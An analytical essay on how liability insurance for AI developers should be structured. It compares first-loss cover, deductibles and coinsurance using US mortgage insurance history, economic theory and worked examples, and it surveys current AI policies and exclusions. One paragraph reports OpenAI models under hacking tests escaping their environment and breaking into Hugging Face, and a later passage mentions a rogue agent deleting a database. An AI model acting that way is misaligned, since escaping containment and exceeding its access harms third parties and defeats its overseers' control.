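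None of this is evidence that lenders took care. An insurer can pay every claim on recklessly chosen loans, and $62 billion of claims suggests, if anything, that many of the loans were bad. The high failure rates don't prove carelessness either, since borrowers with small down payments are more likely to default however carefully a lender chooses them. Milliman also found that loans with the deepest cover failed most often. About 16 percent of loans with more than 30 percent cover failed, compared with 6.6 percent of those with 12 percent cover or less. This doesn't prove carelessness either, because deeper cover leaves the owner of the loan with less at stake but also tends to go with smaller down payments.

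### The capital behind the promise

States had rules meant to ensure that mortgage insurers could pay in a crash. An insurer must put half of its premiums into a contingency reserve for ten years, and can draw on it early only when a year's losses exceed 35 percent of that year's premiums. The model law that US insurance regulators drafted also bars insurers from investing in mortgages, which New York's guaranty companies did before the 1930s, and from having more than 20 percent of their business in one metropolitan area.

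The reserves were smaller than one would expect from the rule. Bhutta and Keys calculate that in 2006 claims took 41 percent of premiums and other expenses took 24 percent, which left at most 35 percent to save. They estimate that insurers saved about 18 percent and that most of the rest probably went to shareholders. MGIC's dividend in 2006 and 2007 was ten times what it had been from 1998 to 2003. Before the worst of the crash, the industry's losses, at 41 percent of premiums, had already passed the level at which insurers may start drawing on their reserves.

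States also generally cap an insurer's risk, meaning its share of the loans it covers, at 25 times its capital, the same limit Fannie Mae expected insurers to keep within. At that limit, losses of 4 percent of the risk would use up all the capital. The industry's ratio was roughly 10-to-1 at the end of 2006, so it could absorb losses of about 10 percent. But the cap is the same for safe and risky loans. Of the loans made from 2005 to 2009 for more than 90 percent of a house's value, 10.8 percent failed, and the average loss on a failed loan was much larger than the usual 30 percent cover. An insurer holding only such loans would therefore have lost nearly 11 percent of its risk, more than all of its capital at 10-to-1. Premiums and safer loans from other years helped make up the difference.

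The GSEs' requirements are now stricter than the states'. Since 2015, the GSEs have based the assets an insurer must hold on the riskiness of each loan it insures. In March 2026, MGIC held $5.8 billion in such assets and was required to hold $2.9 billion. Its risk-to-capital ratio was 9.6-to-1, close to the industry's before the crash, but MGIC has since passed much of its risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, and the loans it insures may also be safer. A uniform policy introduced in 2014 and revised in 2020 limits when an insurer can rescind coverage.

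These requirements make it harder for an insurer to compete by holding too little capital, but only if the GSEs enforce them. Bhutta and Keys wrote in 2018 that the relationships among lenders, insurers and GSEs had not changed, and that nothing structural prevented another race to the bottom. Requiring more capital also encourages lenders to be careful only by giving insurers a stronger reason to check the lenders' work.

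### Who bore the rest of the loss?

From 2001 to 2007, about 60 to 70 percent of private mortgage insurance policies covered loans that went to the GSEs, and private investors bought some of the other insured loans. As in the 1970s, the buyer of a loan took on any loss above the insurer's limit. By the boom, the lender often both chose the borrower and approved the insurance, but once it sold the loan, it usually had nothing to lose if house prices fell.

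The GSEs therefore bore the losses beyond the insurers' cover. Goodman and Zhu of the Urban Institute studied loans with down payments of less than 20 percent that Freddie Mac had bought. Freddie Mac lost 28.7 percent of the balance, even after insurance, on the loans made in 2007 that ended in liquidation. Bhutta and Keys cite this as evidence that Freddie Mac still bore a large risk. MGIC's letter cites the same research as evidence that the insurance worked, since the losses were no worse than on loans with much larger down payments. Both readings are fair, because first-loss cover is meant to absorb the first part of a loss and leave the rest with the lender or whoever has bought the loan.

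But bearing the tail didn't make the GSEs careful. They used their own software to choose which loans to buy and could have refused weak ones, yet they expanded along with the insurers in 2007. The expected government rescue came in 2008 and eventually cost about $191 billion. So for most insured loans in the boom, the lender chose the borrower but didn't bear the tail, and the GSE that bore it could expect taxpayers to help.

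Lenders did keep one important risk. If an insurer rescinded a policy because the lender had misdescribed the loan, the GSE would require the lender to buy the loan back, and the lender then faced the whole loss without insurance. This gave lenders a reason to report borrowers' incomes honestly, but no reason to avoid risky loans that they described accurately.

The penalty also came late. In the crisis, an average of more than forty months passed between a borrower's first missed payment and the insurance claim, and by then some lenders had gone out of business. MGIC cut off more than 2,500 lenders between the start of 2008 and its 2011 letter, but only after they had made the loans.

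The most useful test would compare insured loans that lenders kept with similar loans that they sold. Bhutta and Keys's results for loans above $417,000 come close, since the GSEs couldn't buy those loans. The large loans went bad about as often as smaller ones. But lenders could sell large loans to private investors, at least until that market largely shut down in 2007, so these results don't isolate the lenders who expected to bear the loss. MGIC estimates that banks do keep 25 to 30 percent of the loans it now insures for them, which puts them in much the same position as a savings and loan that bought a policy in 1957.

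### Partial and full guarantees

Comparing two federal programs is another way to test whether a retained loss makes lenders careful. The FHA covers lenders in full, while the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees only part of the principal on loans to veterans and service members. If the lender's stake matters, VA loans should perform better than FHA loans to similar borrowers.

VA loans have performed better than FHA loans, according to research reviewed in *Institutions and Geographic Concentration in VA Mortgage Lending* (Spitzer and Lambie-Hanson 2020). Quigley (2006) found that VA borrowers had generally been riskier than other borrowers, yet lenders foreclosed on them less often than on FHA borrowers and only slightly more often than on borrowers with no government backing. In a 2014 Urban Institute study, Goodman, Seidman and Zhu found that VA loans did better than FHA loans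 after controlling for differences between the borrowers. The result is more striking because 80 percent of VA purchase loans in the 2017 fiscal year had no down payment, while the FHA requires 3.5 percent.

But the size of the guarantee is only one difference between the programs. Goodman, Seidman and Zhu attribute the gap to differences in lending rules generally. Clarkberg and Lapid, of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describe two other features of VA loans that could explain it. Borrowers may have to show enough residual income, the money left each month after major expenses, which is a more direct test of whether they can cope with a setback. VA loans also give borrowers who fall behind stronger protections than many other mortgages, which could prevent some foreclosures even when the lender chose the borrower carelessly. Military pay and pensions may also be steadier than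 the incomes of FHA borrowers with the same credit scores.

Private mortgage insurance is also partial, but a 2016 study by Park, cited by Bhutta and Keys, found that privately insured loans did worse on average than FHA loans. If partial cover were enough to make lenders careful, the privately insured loans should have done better.

The two results might differ because of who bears the remaining loss. Lenders usually sell VA loans through securities guaranteed by Ginnie Mae, a government agency. The company that issues the securities must still pay investors when the VA's guarantee doesn't cover the full loss, so it keeps a stake in the loan. A lender that sold a privately insured loan to a GSE generally kept no stake. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in this literature has isolated it from the differences in borrowers, underwriting and treatment of late payers.

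Even a lender that keeps the remaining loss may not have the money to pay it. Spitzer and Lambie-Hanson cite research showing that by 2016 nonbank lenders made three-quarters of FHA and VA loans, and that they had less capital than banks. For a lender close to failure, a large loss is little worse than a moderate one.

In a 2011 letter, the mortgage insurer MGIC presented three studies of whether insured loans default less often than uninsured loans with similar risks. Genworth, another insurer, compared about 3.8 million insured loans with a million uninsured ones and found that the insured loans were 40 percent less likely to default. The consulting firm Promontory found a smaller gap, with 14.9 percent of insured loans and 18 percent of uninsured loans defaulting within five years. An earlier Milliman study, commissioned by MICA, found default rates 24 to 48 percent lower on insured loans.

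All three used the same loan records, which MGIC acknowledges are missing many second mortgages. Many of the uninsured loans were piggyback loans from the boom, which makes them a poor comparison. The results may still mean that insurers screened out some bad loans, or that lenders sent the worst ones elsewhere. But they don't support the argument about the lender's stake, because a lender that keeps an uninsured loan bears the whole loss. If that stake mattered most, the uninsured loans that lenders kept should have done better than insured ones.

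### The 5 percent rule

With the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to give companies that sold loans a stake in them again. The act led to a rule that a company packaging loans into securities must keep 5 percent of the credit risk, and the rule has applied to home loans since 2015. The company can do this in two ways, both unlike first-loss cover. It can keep 5 percent of every class of security it issues, which works like coinsurance, or a first-loss piece worth 5 percent of the whole issue, which works like a deductible.

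The company could defeat the rule by passing its 5 percent to someone else. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Credit Risk Retention (Regulation RR)* (2023) therefore restricts hedging, transferring and borrowing against the retained share. A hedge here is a contract that pays the company when its share loses value, so someone else takes the loss while the company keeps the investment on paper. The text in Deloitte's *Transfer of Risk Retention* also bars the company from selling the share, with some exceptions. An excess policy would similarly let an AI company with first-loss cover pass the losses above that cover to another insurer.

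MGIC argued in 2011 that mortgage insurance should count toward the 5 percent that the rule would require sellers to keep. It pointed out that insurers typically take 12 to 35 percent of the risk on a loan, or two to seven times as much. But the insurer bears that risk, not the seller. On a $360,000 loan with 25 percent cover, the insurer could lose up to about $90,000, while a seller that kept 5 percent of the loan would have $18,000 at stake. If the insurance replaced the 5 percent, the seller would have nothing at stake unless it had misdescribed the loan. The insurer would have good reason to check the seller's work, as it had in 2007.

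The exemptions matter more than the 5 percent requirement. Regulators first proposed to exempt loans with large down payments, which MGIC opposed because most of its customers' loans would still have been subject to the rule. The final rule instead exempted loans that meet general federal standards for the borrower's ability to repay. Loans with FHA or other government insurance are also exempt. A lender that sells its loans to a GSE does not have to keep 5 percent of the risk either, because the GSEs' own guarantees satisfy the rule while they remain under government control. By MGIC's count, the GSEs and government insurance programs accounted for more than 95 percent of US home lending in 2011.

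## Which losses does each type of policy leave with an AI developer?

A mortgage lender could escape most losses above the insurer's limit by selling the loan. An AI developer can't sell its liability for harm, but it can escape part of it by running out of money. Most companies have limited liability, so creditors can take the company's assets but not its shareholders'. How much a developer can lose therefore depends on its assets as well as its insurance.

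Suppose injured people win damages of L from a developer with assets A, and an insurer pays part of the damages, I. The developer pays the rest as far as its assets allow, or min(L − I, A), and the injured people go without the remaining max(L − I − A, 0). Once assets and policy limits are taken into account, the developer's retained loss is as follows:

- with no cover, it retains min(L, A);
- with first-loss cover up to a limit K, it retains max(L − K, 0), or A if that is smaller;
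- with a deductible D and cover from there up to U, it retains min(L, D) + max(L − U, 0), or A if that is smaller;
- with coinsurance, where the developer's share is c and the insurer pays at most K, it retains L − min((1 − c)L, K), or A if that is smaller.

A developer's incentive to take care depends on how much its expected retained loss falls when it does. If it would lose the same amount whatever it did, even a large retained loss would give it no reason to spend money on safety. A precaution that lowers the chance of a loss from p to q is worth (p − q) times the retained loss to the developer. One that makes the loss smaller, but no less likely, is worth p times the fall in the retained loss.

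These two values can differ greatly under the same policy. With a $2 billion deductible and full cover above it, a developer that halves the chance of a $10 billion loss also halves what it expects to pay. If it instead cuts the loss to $5 billion, it still pays the same $2 billion.

### One safety measure under five policies

The following example uses invented figures that keep the arithmetic simple. A developer has $50 billion left after paying its insurance premium. Each year it faces a 20 percent chance of a $100 million claim, a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion claim and a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It is legally liable for all of this harm.

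A safety measure would halve the chance of each loss. Without it, the expected harm each year is $20 million from the ordinary claim, $100 million from the major claim and $1 billion from the catastrophe, or $1.12 billion in total. The measure would therefore prevent $560 million of expected harm a year, and it is worth adopting if it costs less than that. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, uses the same test for whether a precaution is cost-justified.

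The developer compares the measure's cost with its own expected saving. The measure lowers the chances of the three losses by 10, 0.5 and 0.05 percentage points, so an uninsured developer's expected saving is 10 percent of $100 million, plus 0.5 percent of $10 billion, plus 0.05 percent of the $50 billion it would lose in a catastrophe. The last column below repeats this calculation for each policy, assuming the premium stays the same whether or not the developer adopts the measure.

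| Policy | Retained from $100 million claim | Retained from $10 billion claim | Retained from $1 trillion catastrophe | Developer's yearly saving from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | $100 million | $10 billion | $50 billion | $10m + $50m + $25m = $85m |
| First-loss cover up to $2 billion | $0 | $8 billion | $50 billion | $0 + $40m + $25m = $65m |
| Coinsurance, insurer pays 20 percent of each loss, up to $2 billion | $80 million | $8 billion | $50 billion | $8m + $40m + $25m = $73m |
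| Deductible of $2 billion, cover from there to $20 billion | $100 million | $2 billion | $50 billion | $10m + $10m + $25m = $45m |
| Full cover up to $20 billion | $0 | $0 | $50 billion | $0 + $0 + $25m = $25m |

First-loss cover removes the developer's incentive to prevent the ordinary claim but leaves four-fifths of its incentive to prevent the major one. If the measure cost $70 million, a developer with no insurance or with coinsurance would adopt it, but a developer with first-loss cover would not.

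In the catastrophe, the developer loses its $50 billion under every policy. The insurer's $2 billion or $20 billion goes to the victims and doesn't reduce the developer's loss, because the developer owes far more than it can pay either way. Halving the chance of the catastrophe saves society $500 million a year but saves the developer only $25 million. Changing which losses the policy covers can't narrow that gap while the premium is fixed, because the developer can't lose more than it has.

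A developer with only $5 billion in assets and the same first-loss cover would have less reason to adopt the measure. It would retain $5 billion of the major claim, instead of $8 billion, and $5 billion of the catastrophe. The measure would save it $27.5 million a year, with $25 million from the major claim and $2.5 million from the catastrophe.

Comparing first-loss cover with the deductible is also not quite fair, because the insurer pays up to $18 billion under the deductible but at most $2 billion under first-loss cover. Suppose the policy with the deductible covers only losses between $2 billion and $4 billion, so that its insurer also pays at most $2 billion. The developer then retains the whole ordinary claim and $8 billion of the major one, and the measure saves it $75 million ($10 million + $40 million + $25 million). For the same maximum payment, the deductible therefore preserves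 the most incentive ($75 million), followed by coinsurance ($73 million) and first-loss cover ($65 million).

First-loss cover leaves the developer with a reason to prevent major harm because its limit is low, and any policy with an equally low limit would do much the same. The only effect of having the insurer pay first is to weaken the incentive to prevent ordinary harm. Each additional $1 billion of first-loss cover reduces the developer's saving by $5 million, until only the $25 million from the catastrophe remains at $10 billion of cover.

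The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. If courts treated the measure as sufficient care, adopting it would free the developer from liability, and every saving in the last column would double, to $170 million for the uninsured developer and $130 million for the one with first-loss cover. But the victims of any remaining accidents would bear the whole loss.

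### The case for a deductible

The best-known argument for deductibles comes from Arrow (1963), *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. Arrow proved that if the premium depends only on the policy's expected payout, usually with a markup for costs, a buyer who dislikes risk will choose a policy that pays nothing for losses up to a fixed amount and covers everything above it. This argument does not depend on policyholders being careless.

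Arrow argues that money is worth most to the buyer after the worst loss. In the example, the $100 million claim is 20 times as likely as the $10 billion claim, so a policy that paid $1 million less for the small claim could pay $20 million more for the large one at the same expected cost. A buyer who disliked risk would accept that trade and keep making similar ones until the policy paid nothing for small claims. First-loss cover instead pays the first part of a loss and stops at its limit, so it gives no further help with the largest losses, when the buyer needs it most.

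This proof leaves out two features of AI liability. It assumes that the buyer bears everything the insurer does not pay and that the buyer's behavior does not affect the chance of a loss. Arrow knew the second assumption was unrealistic. He wrote that an insured event should ideally be outside the policyholder's control but never completely is, since carelessness makes even a fire somewhat more likely.

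### When the insurer can't see how careful the developer is

Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analyzed policies for buyers who can reduce their own risk, both when the insurer can observe their care and when it can't. His model allows only one size of loss, so it addresses how much cover to buy but not which part of a loss to insure. Parra and Winter (2025), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, review later research and prove that when losses can vary in size and the insurer can't observe care, some insurance is always better than none and full insurance is never best.

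Both results come from comparing the benefit of a little more cover with its effect on care. A little cover gives an uninsured buyer real relief from risk. It also makes the buyer slightly less careful, but the insurer pays so little of any loss that this costs it almost nothing. A buyer who is almost fully insured has little risk left to remove, but the insurer pays for nearly all the harm caused by the buyer's reduced care.

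The part of a loss that a policy should leave uninsured depends on what the insurer can learn from the loss about the buyer's care. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that the buyer should pay more after outcomes that carelessness makes more likely. If care affects only whether an accident happens and not how bad it is, the insurer can't learn anything about the buyer's care from the size of the loss. Making the buyer pay more for a larger loss would then expose it to extra risk without making it more careful. The best policy therefore has a deductible, so the buyer pays the same fixed amount after every accident that causes at least that much loss. Holmström's reason for a deductible differs from Arrow's.

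Parra and Winter also consider the opposite case, in which the buyer can't prevent the accident but can limit the damage, as when a homeowner strengthens a house against earthquakes. A small loss is then a sign of care, and the insurer would ideally reward it by paying more than the loss. But that would tempt buyers to cause small losses, so the best workable policy pays small losses in full and makes the buyer share in larger ones.

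This is the closest this theory comes to recommending first-loss cover. But the best policy in this case normally keeps paying part of each additional dollar of loss above the threshold, whereas first-loss cover stops at its limit. Parra and Winter treat the result mainly as a warning that deductibles work badly when care affects the size of a loss. US mortgage insurance is an exception to their statement that real insurance contracts do not cover small losses in full.

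AI developers can take both kinds of precaution. Testing a model before release may prevent an accident, while a quick way to shut the model down may limit the damage. Suppose a second measure halves the size of each loss in the example but leaves its chance unchanged. Society again saves $560 million a year, but the developer saves much less:

| Policy | Measure that halves the chances | Measure that halves the sizes |
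|---|---|---|
| No cover | $85m | $60m |
| First-loss cover up to $2 billion | $65m | $50m |
| Coinsurance, insurer pays 20 percent, up to $2 billion | $73m | $48m |
| Deductible of $2 billion, cover to $20 billion | $45m | $10m |
| Full cover up to $20 billion | $25m | $0 |

When the major claim falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, a developer with first-loss cover retains a loss of $3 billion instead of $8 billion. At a 1 percent annual chance of the claim, that reduction is worth $50 million a year. A developer with the deductible and cover to $20 billion pays $2 billion of the major claim in either case, so it saves only the $10 million from the ordinary claim. None of the policies gives the developer a reason to shrink the catastrophe, because a loss of either $500 billion or $1 trillion would ruin it.

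First-loss cover now gives slightly better incentives than coinsurance. But with the smaller policy that covers losses between $2 billion and $4 billion, the developer would save $60 million by taking care, as much as if it were uninsured. So even when care affects only the size of the loss, first-loss cover does not give the best incentives in this example. In exchange, it protects the developer from ordinary claims, but a company with $50 billion hardly needs that protection.

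Theory doesn't always favor making the insured pay more for a larger loss. Parra and Winter give an example with possible losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the insured takes no care, the chances of these losses are 10, 40, 10 and 40 percent. Greater care moves them toward 40, 10, 40 and 10 percent. Losses of 2 and 4 therefore suggest carelessness, so the best policy makes the insured pay more after a loss of 2 than after a loss of 3. The insured's payment should rise steadily with the loss only if larger losses are stronger evidence of carelessness. In AI, the size of a loss may depend more on how many people were using the model than on how carefully the developer built it.

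All of these models also assume that the insured dislikes risk. Holmström notes that otherwise moral hazard could easily be avoided by letting the insured bear the whole loss. A large company may be almost indifferent to risk, since its shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Economists have therefore long been puzzled that corporations buy insurance at all. Parra and Winter suggest that corporations are often buying the insurer's expertise in assessing and reducing particular risks. That could give a rich developer a reason to insure claims it could easily pay itself, if the insurer knew more than the developer about preventing them.

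### Why a company with limited assets wants a limit

Letting the company bear the whole loss works only if it can pay. Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, argue that insurance policies have upper limits because of bankruptcy law. Once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the buyer, additional cover benefits only the buyer's creditors.

The policy with full cover up to $20 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of paying $20 billion in the catastrophe. This adds $20 million a year to the insurer's expected payout, and so to a fair premium. The developer would lose its $50 billion in the catastrophe with or without the policy, so that $20 million buys it no protection.

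In a simple model of this problem, Parra and Winter find that the buyer fully insures every loss up to a certain size and buys no cover for larger ones. Such a policy might pay a $10 billion claim in full and nothing toward a $1 trillion one. *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules With Policyholders' Limited Liability and Background Risk* (Hofmann, von Häfen and Nell, 2019) explains that Huberman and colleagues get a more familiar contract by assuming that the payout never falls as the loss grows and never exceeds the loss. The insurer then pays up to a limit, and still pays that limit when the loss is larger.

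*Optimal insurance design under limited liability* (Bergesio, Koch-Medina and Munari, 2025) adds the requirement that the retained loss also rise with the total loss. The best policy for the buyer is then a capped deductible, in which the insurer pays nothing up to one amount and all of the loss between that amount and a higher one. If the deductible is zero, this is first-loss cover.

This literature therefore supports limits, but not as a way to make companies careful. A limit suits the buyer because the buyer doesn't count the harm its victims would bear. The limit a buyer prefers also depends on how large a loss it could survive, so a developer with $50 billion might want a limit far above the $2 billion that would keep it worried about a major claim. A designer who wants a low limit for safety can't assume the developer would choose the same one.

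At the other extreme, a company may not want any insurance against a loss that would ruin it. An earlier working paper by the same economists, *Limited Liability and the Demand for Coinsurance by Individuals and Corporations* (2021), considers companies that don't mind risk. If such a company faces a single possible loss that would bankrupt it, and the premium is fair, it will insure either fully or not at all. In the example, full cover for the $1 trillion catastrophe alone would cost the developer $1 billion a year but spare it an expected loss of only $50 million, so it would have no financial reason to buy.

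Companies can also choose to have fewer assets. Parra and Winter cite a New York case in which a taxi business put its cabs into separate companies and deliberately kept little money in them. An AI developer that moved risky work into a poorly funded subsidiary would likewise reduce its retained loss without making anyone safer.

The insurer usually has a say in how to fight a liability claim, but it has less to gain from defending the case well if it pays only part of the judgment. In *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, Danzon (1985) allowed for mistaken court decisions and expensive legal defense under a negligence rule. She concluded that the best liability policy is unlikely to include an automatic deductible or coinsurance, and that the insured should pay a smaller share than under a policy covering the insured's own losses.

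First-loss cover could lead the insurer and the developer to disagree about whether to settle. Suppose victims with a $10 billion claim offer to settle for $3 billion, and the developer has a 30 percent chance of winning in court. With $2 billion of first-loss cover, the insurer would pay $2 billion in a settlement, or an expected $1.4 billion plus legal costs at trial. The developer would pay $1 billion in a settlement, or an expected $5.6 billion at trial. Unless legal costs exceed $600 million, the insurer would rather go to trial, while the developer would much rather settle. A first-loss contract for AI would therefore need to specify who can accept a settlement.

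### When the premium follows the risk

So far the premium has been the same whether or not the developer adopts the safety measure, much as mortgage insurers' premiums barely reflected risk before the crash. An insurer that can observe the measure can charge less to a developer that adopts it.

Suppose the premium for the first-loss policy always equals the insurer's expected payout. Before the measure, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year for the ordinary claim (20 percent of $100 million), $20 million for the major claim (1 percent of $2 billion) and $2 million for the catastrophe (0.1 percent of $2 billion), so the premium is $42 million. The measure halves all three chances, which lowers the premium to $21 million. The developer saves $21 million in premium and $65 million from its lower retained losses, or $86 million in total.

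This is $1 million more than the uninsured developer saves. In a catastrophe, this developer has paid in advance for $2 billion of harm beyond its own $50 billion, which an uninsured developer would ignore. Halving the 0.1 percent chance of that harm is worth $1 million.

The effect grows with the amount of cover. For the policy with full cover up to $20 billion, the expected payout falls from $140 million to $70 million, and the developer saves $95 million in total ($25 million + $70 million). This policy gave the weakest incentive of the five when the premium was fixed, but an accurate premium makes its incentive stronger than that of first-loss cover. The argument for a low limit therefore depends on the insurer being unable to observe the developer's care or unwilling to reflect it in the premium.

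An insurer might notice only some of the improvement. If the premium fell by only half as much as the expected payout, the developer would save $75.5 million with first-loss cover and $60 million with full cover. In this example, full cover gives the stronger incentive only if the premium reflects more than about 82 percent of the fall in the expected payout. The example doesn't show whether insurers can judge an AI developer's precautions that accurately in practice.

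Holmström proved that any evidence about care, however unreliable, can improve a contract if it adds information beyond what can be inferred from the loss and costs nothing to collect and use. To save money, an insurer can collect evidence in randomly chosen cases or only after a bad outcome, as mortgage insurers did when they checked loan files after a default.

The cheapest evidence of a developer's risk is its record of past claims. Parra and Winter show that if an insurer already knows how risky a customer is, it has no reason to raise the next premium after an accident. If the insurer is unsure, an accident suggests that the customer is riskier than it thought, so it raises the premium. Expecting this gives the customer a reason to be careful now.

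Claims records are much more informative about common losses than about rare ones. In the example, a developer without the safety measure has a 33 percent chance of going five years without a $100 million claim, and one with it has a 59 percent chance. For the $10 billion claim, the chances are 95 percent without the measure and 98 percent with it. An insurer that saw no claims for five years would therefore learn something about the developer's ordinary safety but almost nothing about its chance of a major accident.

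This is a better argument for having the insurer pay first. First-loss cover weakens the developer's incentive to prevent ordinary claims, but those are also the claims for which an insurer can most easily restore the incentive through the premium. If the premium reflected only the ordinary claims, the measure would save the developer another $10 million, for a total of $75 million. It would save the same amount under the deductible with an equal maximum payment and a fixed premium. Losing some incentive to prevent small accidents may also matter less because, as Trout argues, market forces already give companies reasons to avoid them.

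## What insurance do AI developers and deployers have now?

Unlike the developer in the earlier example, real developers are not legally liable for all the harm their systems do, and a liability policy pays only what the insured owes. How much an AI company could lose, with or without insurance, therefore depends first on when courts would make it pay.

In the United States, AI companies' liability for harm comes mainly from state tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. A negligence claim succeeds if the company failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. A product liability claim succeeds if the company sold a defective product, in some cases even if it was careful. If the alleged defect is in the design, though, many courts ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which comes close to asking whether the company was careless. Either claim can be brought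 against the developer, the deployer or both. Companies can also be sued under copyright, defamation and discrimination law.

It's not entirely clear how these rules apply to AI agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists open questions that Anthropic described to investors, including whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. The answer affects how much risk a developer retains, because someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence.

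An incident in July 2026 shows how little the law provides when the parties have no contract. Some OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking skill, with their safeguards off, escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by a Washington think tank, reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and for $100 million worth of computing to strengthen the community's defenses. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when the study came out.

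Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance does little without liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for harming others has no reason to buy liability insurance. Forcing it to buy a policy wouldn't help much, since the insurer would base the premium on the claims it expected to pay, which could be far less than the harm. In the earlier example, the safety measure was worth $65 million a year to a developer with first-loss cover. If victims recovered damages in only half of all cases, it would be worth $32.5 million. Weil advocates AI liability, but this point follows from what liability insurance is.

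A bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would fill part of the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face's complaint seems to concern such an action. In early December 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

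### Silent cover

Most businesses that use AI have no insurance policy written for it. They have general liability, professional, cyber and other policies bought for other reasons, often before generative AI was widely used. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent-AI exposure" for an AI loss that falls under a policy not clearly written with AI in mind. The policy neither names nor excludes AI, so the insurer may have to pay.

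Whether an existing policy covers an AI-related loss can depend on how the parties describe the loss. A lawyer who files a brief with an invented citation has probably made an ordinary professional error, and the lawyer's professional policy may well pay. A fake video of an executive ordering a transfer might fall under a crime policy or a cyber policy. It is harder to tell which policy, if any, covers a loss caused by an AI agent. After the Hugging Face break-in, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what a rogue agent does. A company in PocketOS's position could find that its cover for a deleted database depends on that definition.

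Silent cover also does little to encourage care. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks, so a careful customer pays no less than a careless one. Insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, found that they collected little data on customers' AI use. AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was silent.

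### Exclusions

Insurers have responded by asking for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Many American policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. An insurer can change a standard policy by attaching an endorsement, a short text that adds or removes cover. ISO's endorsements excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. By July, ISO was drafting another set for AI agents.

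Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. CSIS points out that the insurer could refuse to pay if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. Great American and AIG also filed for exclusions. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but it has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

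More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI risks, but the number of customers who have lost cover could be much smaller than these figures imply, as AIG's example suggests. A table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight lines of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes the gap in cover look larger than it is, because each line is meant to cover only certain risks. For example, employment practices insurance still covers a claim that a hiring tool discriminated, so it matters little that the other seven lines don't.

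Insurers have reason to be nervous about AI, because losses and claims vary too widely for an average to yield a sensible premium. Those listed by CSIS range from about 800 Canadian dollars, for Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. CSIS treats them all as cases of a system confidently generating false content. That description doesn't fit the copyright settlement, but an insurer with a vaguely worded policy might have to worry about every case on the list.

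Other insurers still cover AI losses but add a sublimit, a lower limit for one kind of loss. A cyber policy with a $10 million limit might pay no more than $500,000 for a loss caused by AI. Apart from any deductible, this is first-loss cover. Insurers use sublimits to contain their exposure, which also seems to be why MGIC insisted on the option to pay only 20 percent of a claim.

### Policies written for AI

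A few insurers, by contrast, sell policies that explicitly cover AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re introduced the oldest, aiSure, in 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on how well an AI system should perform, measured by its error rate, for example, and the policy pays if the system falls short. One of the insured systems screens mortgages. HSB, an American subsidiary of Munich Re, also markets AI cover.

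This trigger is similar to a deductible, but it is measured in errors instead of dollars. If the agreed error rate is 5 percent and the actual rate is 8 percent, the customer bears the cost of the errors it expected, and the insurance applies only because there were more. First-loss cover would instead pay for the first errors and leave the customer to bear the cost of an unusually high number.

Most of the newer policies respond to particular kinds of failure or to lawsuits:

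- Armilla began selling AI liability cover in April 2025, with Lloyd's syndicates (groups of investors that underwrite policies there) bearing the risk. Its policies cover underperformance, invented or inaccurate output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer.
- AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025 and ties its cover to a safety standard of its own, insures customers for up to $50 million. One of them is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.
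- Testudo followed in January 2026 with a policy for medium and large companies that deploy generative AI. It pays when somebody makes a legal claim during the policy period.
- AXA XL had added generative AI to its cyber policy in October 2024, covering data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act.

Other insurers at Lloyd's and elsewhere have added AI cover to existing products, as CFC did in seven product lines in June 2026. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 products and exclusions, and found that insurers emphasize different risks. For example, Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC concentrate on intellectual property and technology errors, while Apollo concentrates on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. The comparison relies mostly on what insurers publicly say they cover, since the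 contracts are generally private. Contracts can cover less than insurers advertise, so Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered risks as an upper bound.

The deductibles are also in the private contracts, so the public descriptions don't show whether any of these policies pays from the first dollar. For a serious loss, it would make little difference. If one company had $25 million of first-loss cover and another had $25 million of cover above a $250,000 deductible, and each faced a $200 million claim, both insurers would pay $25 million and both companies would pay the remaining $175 million.

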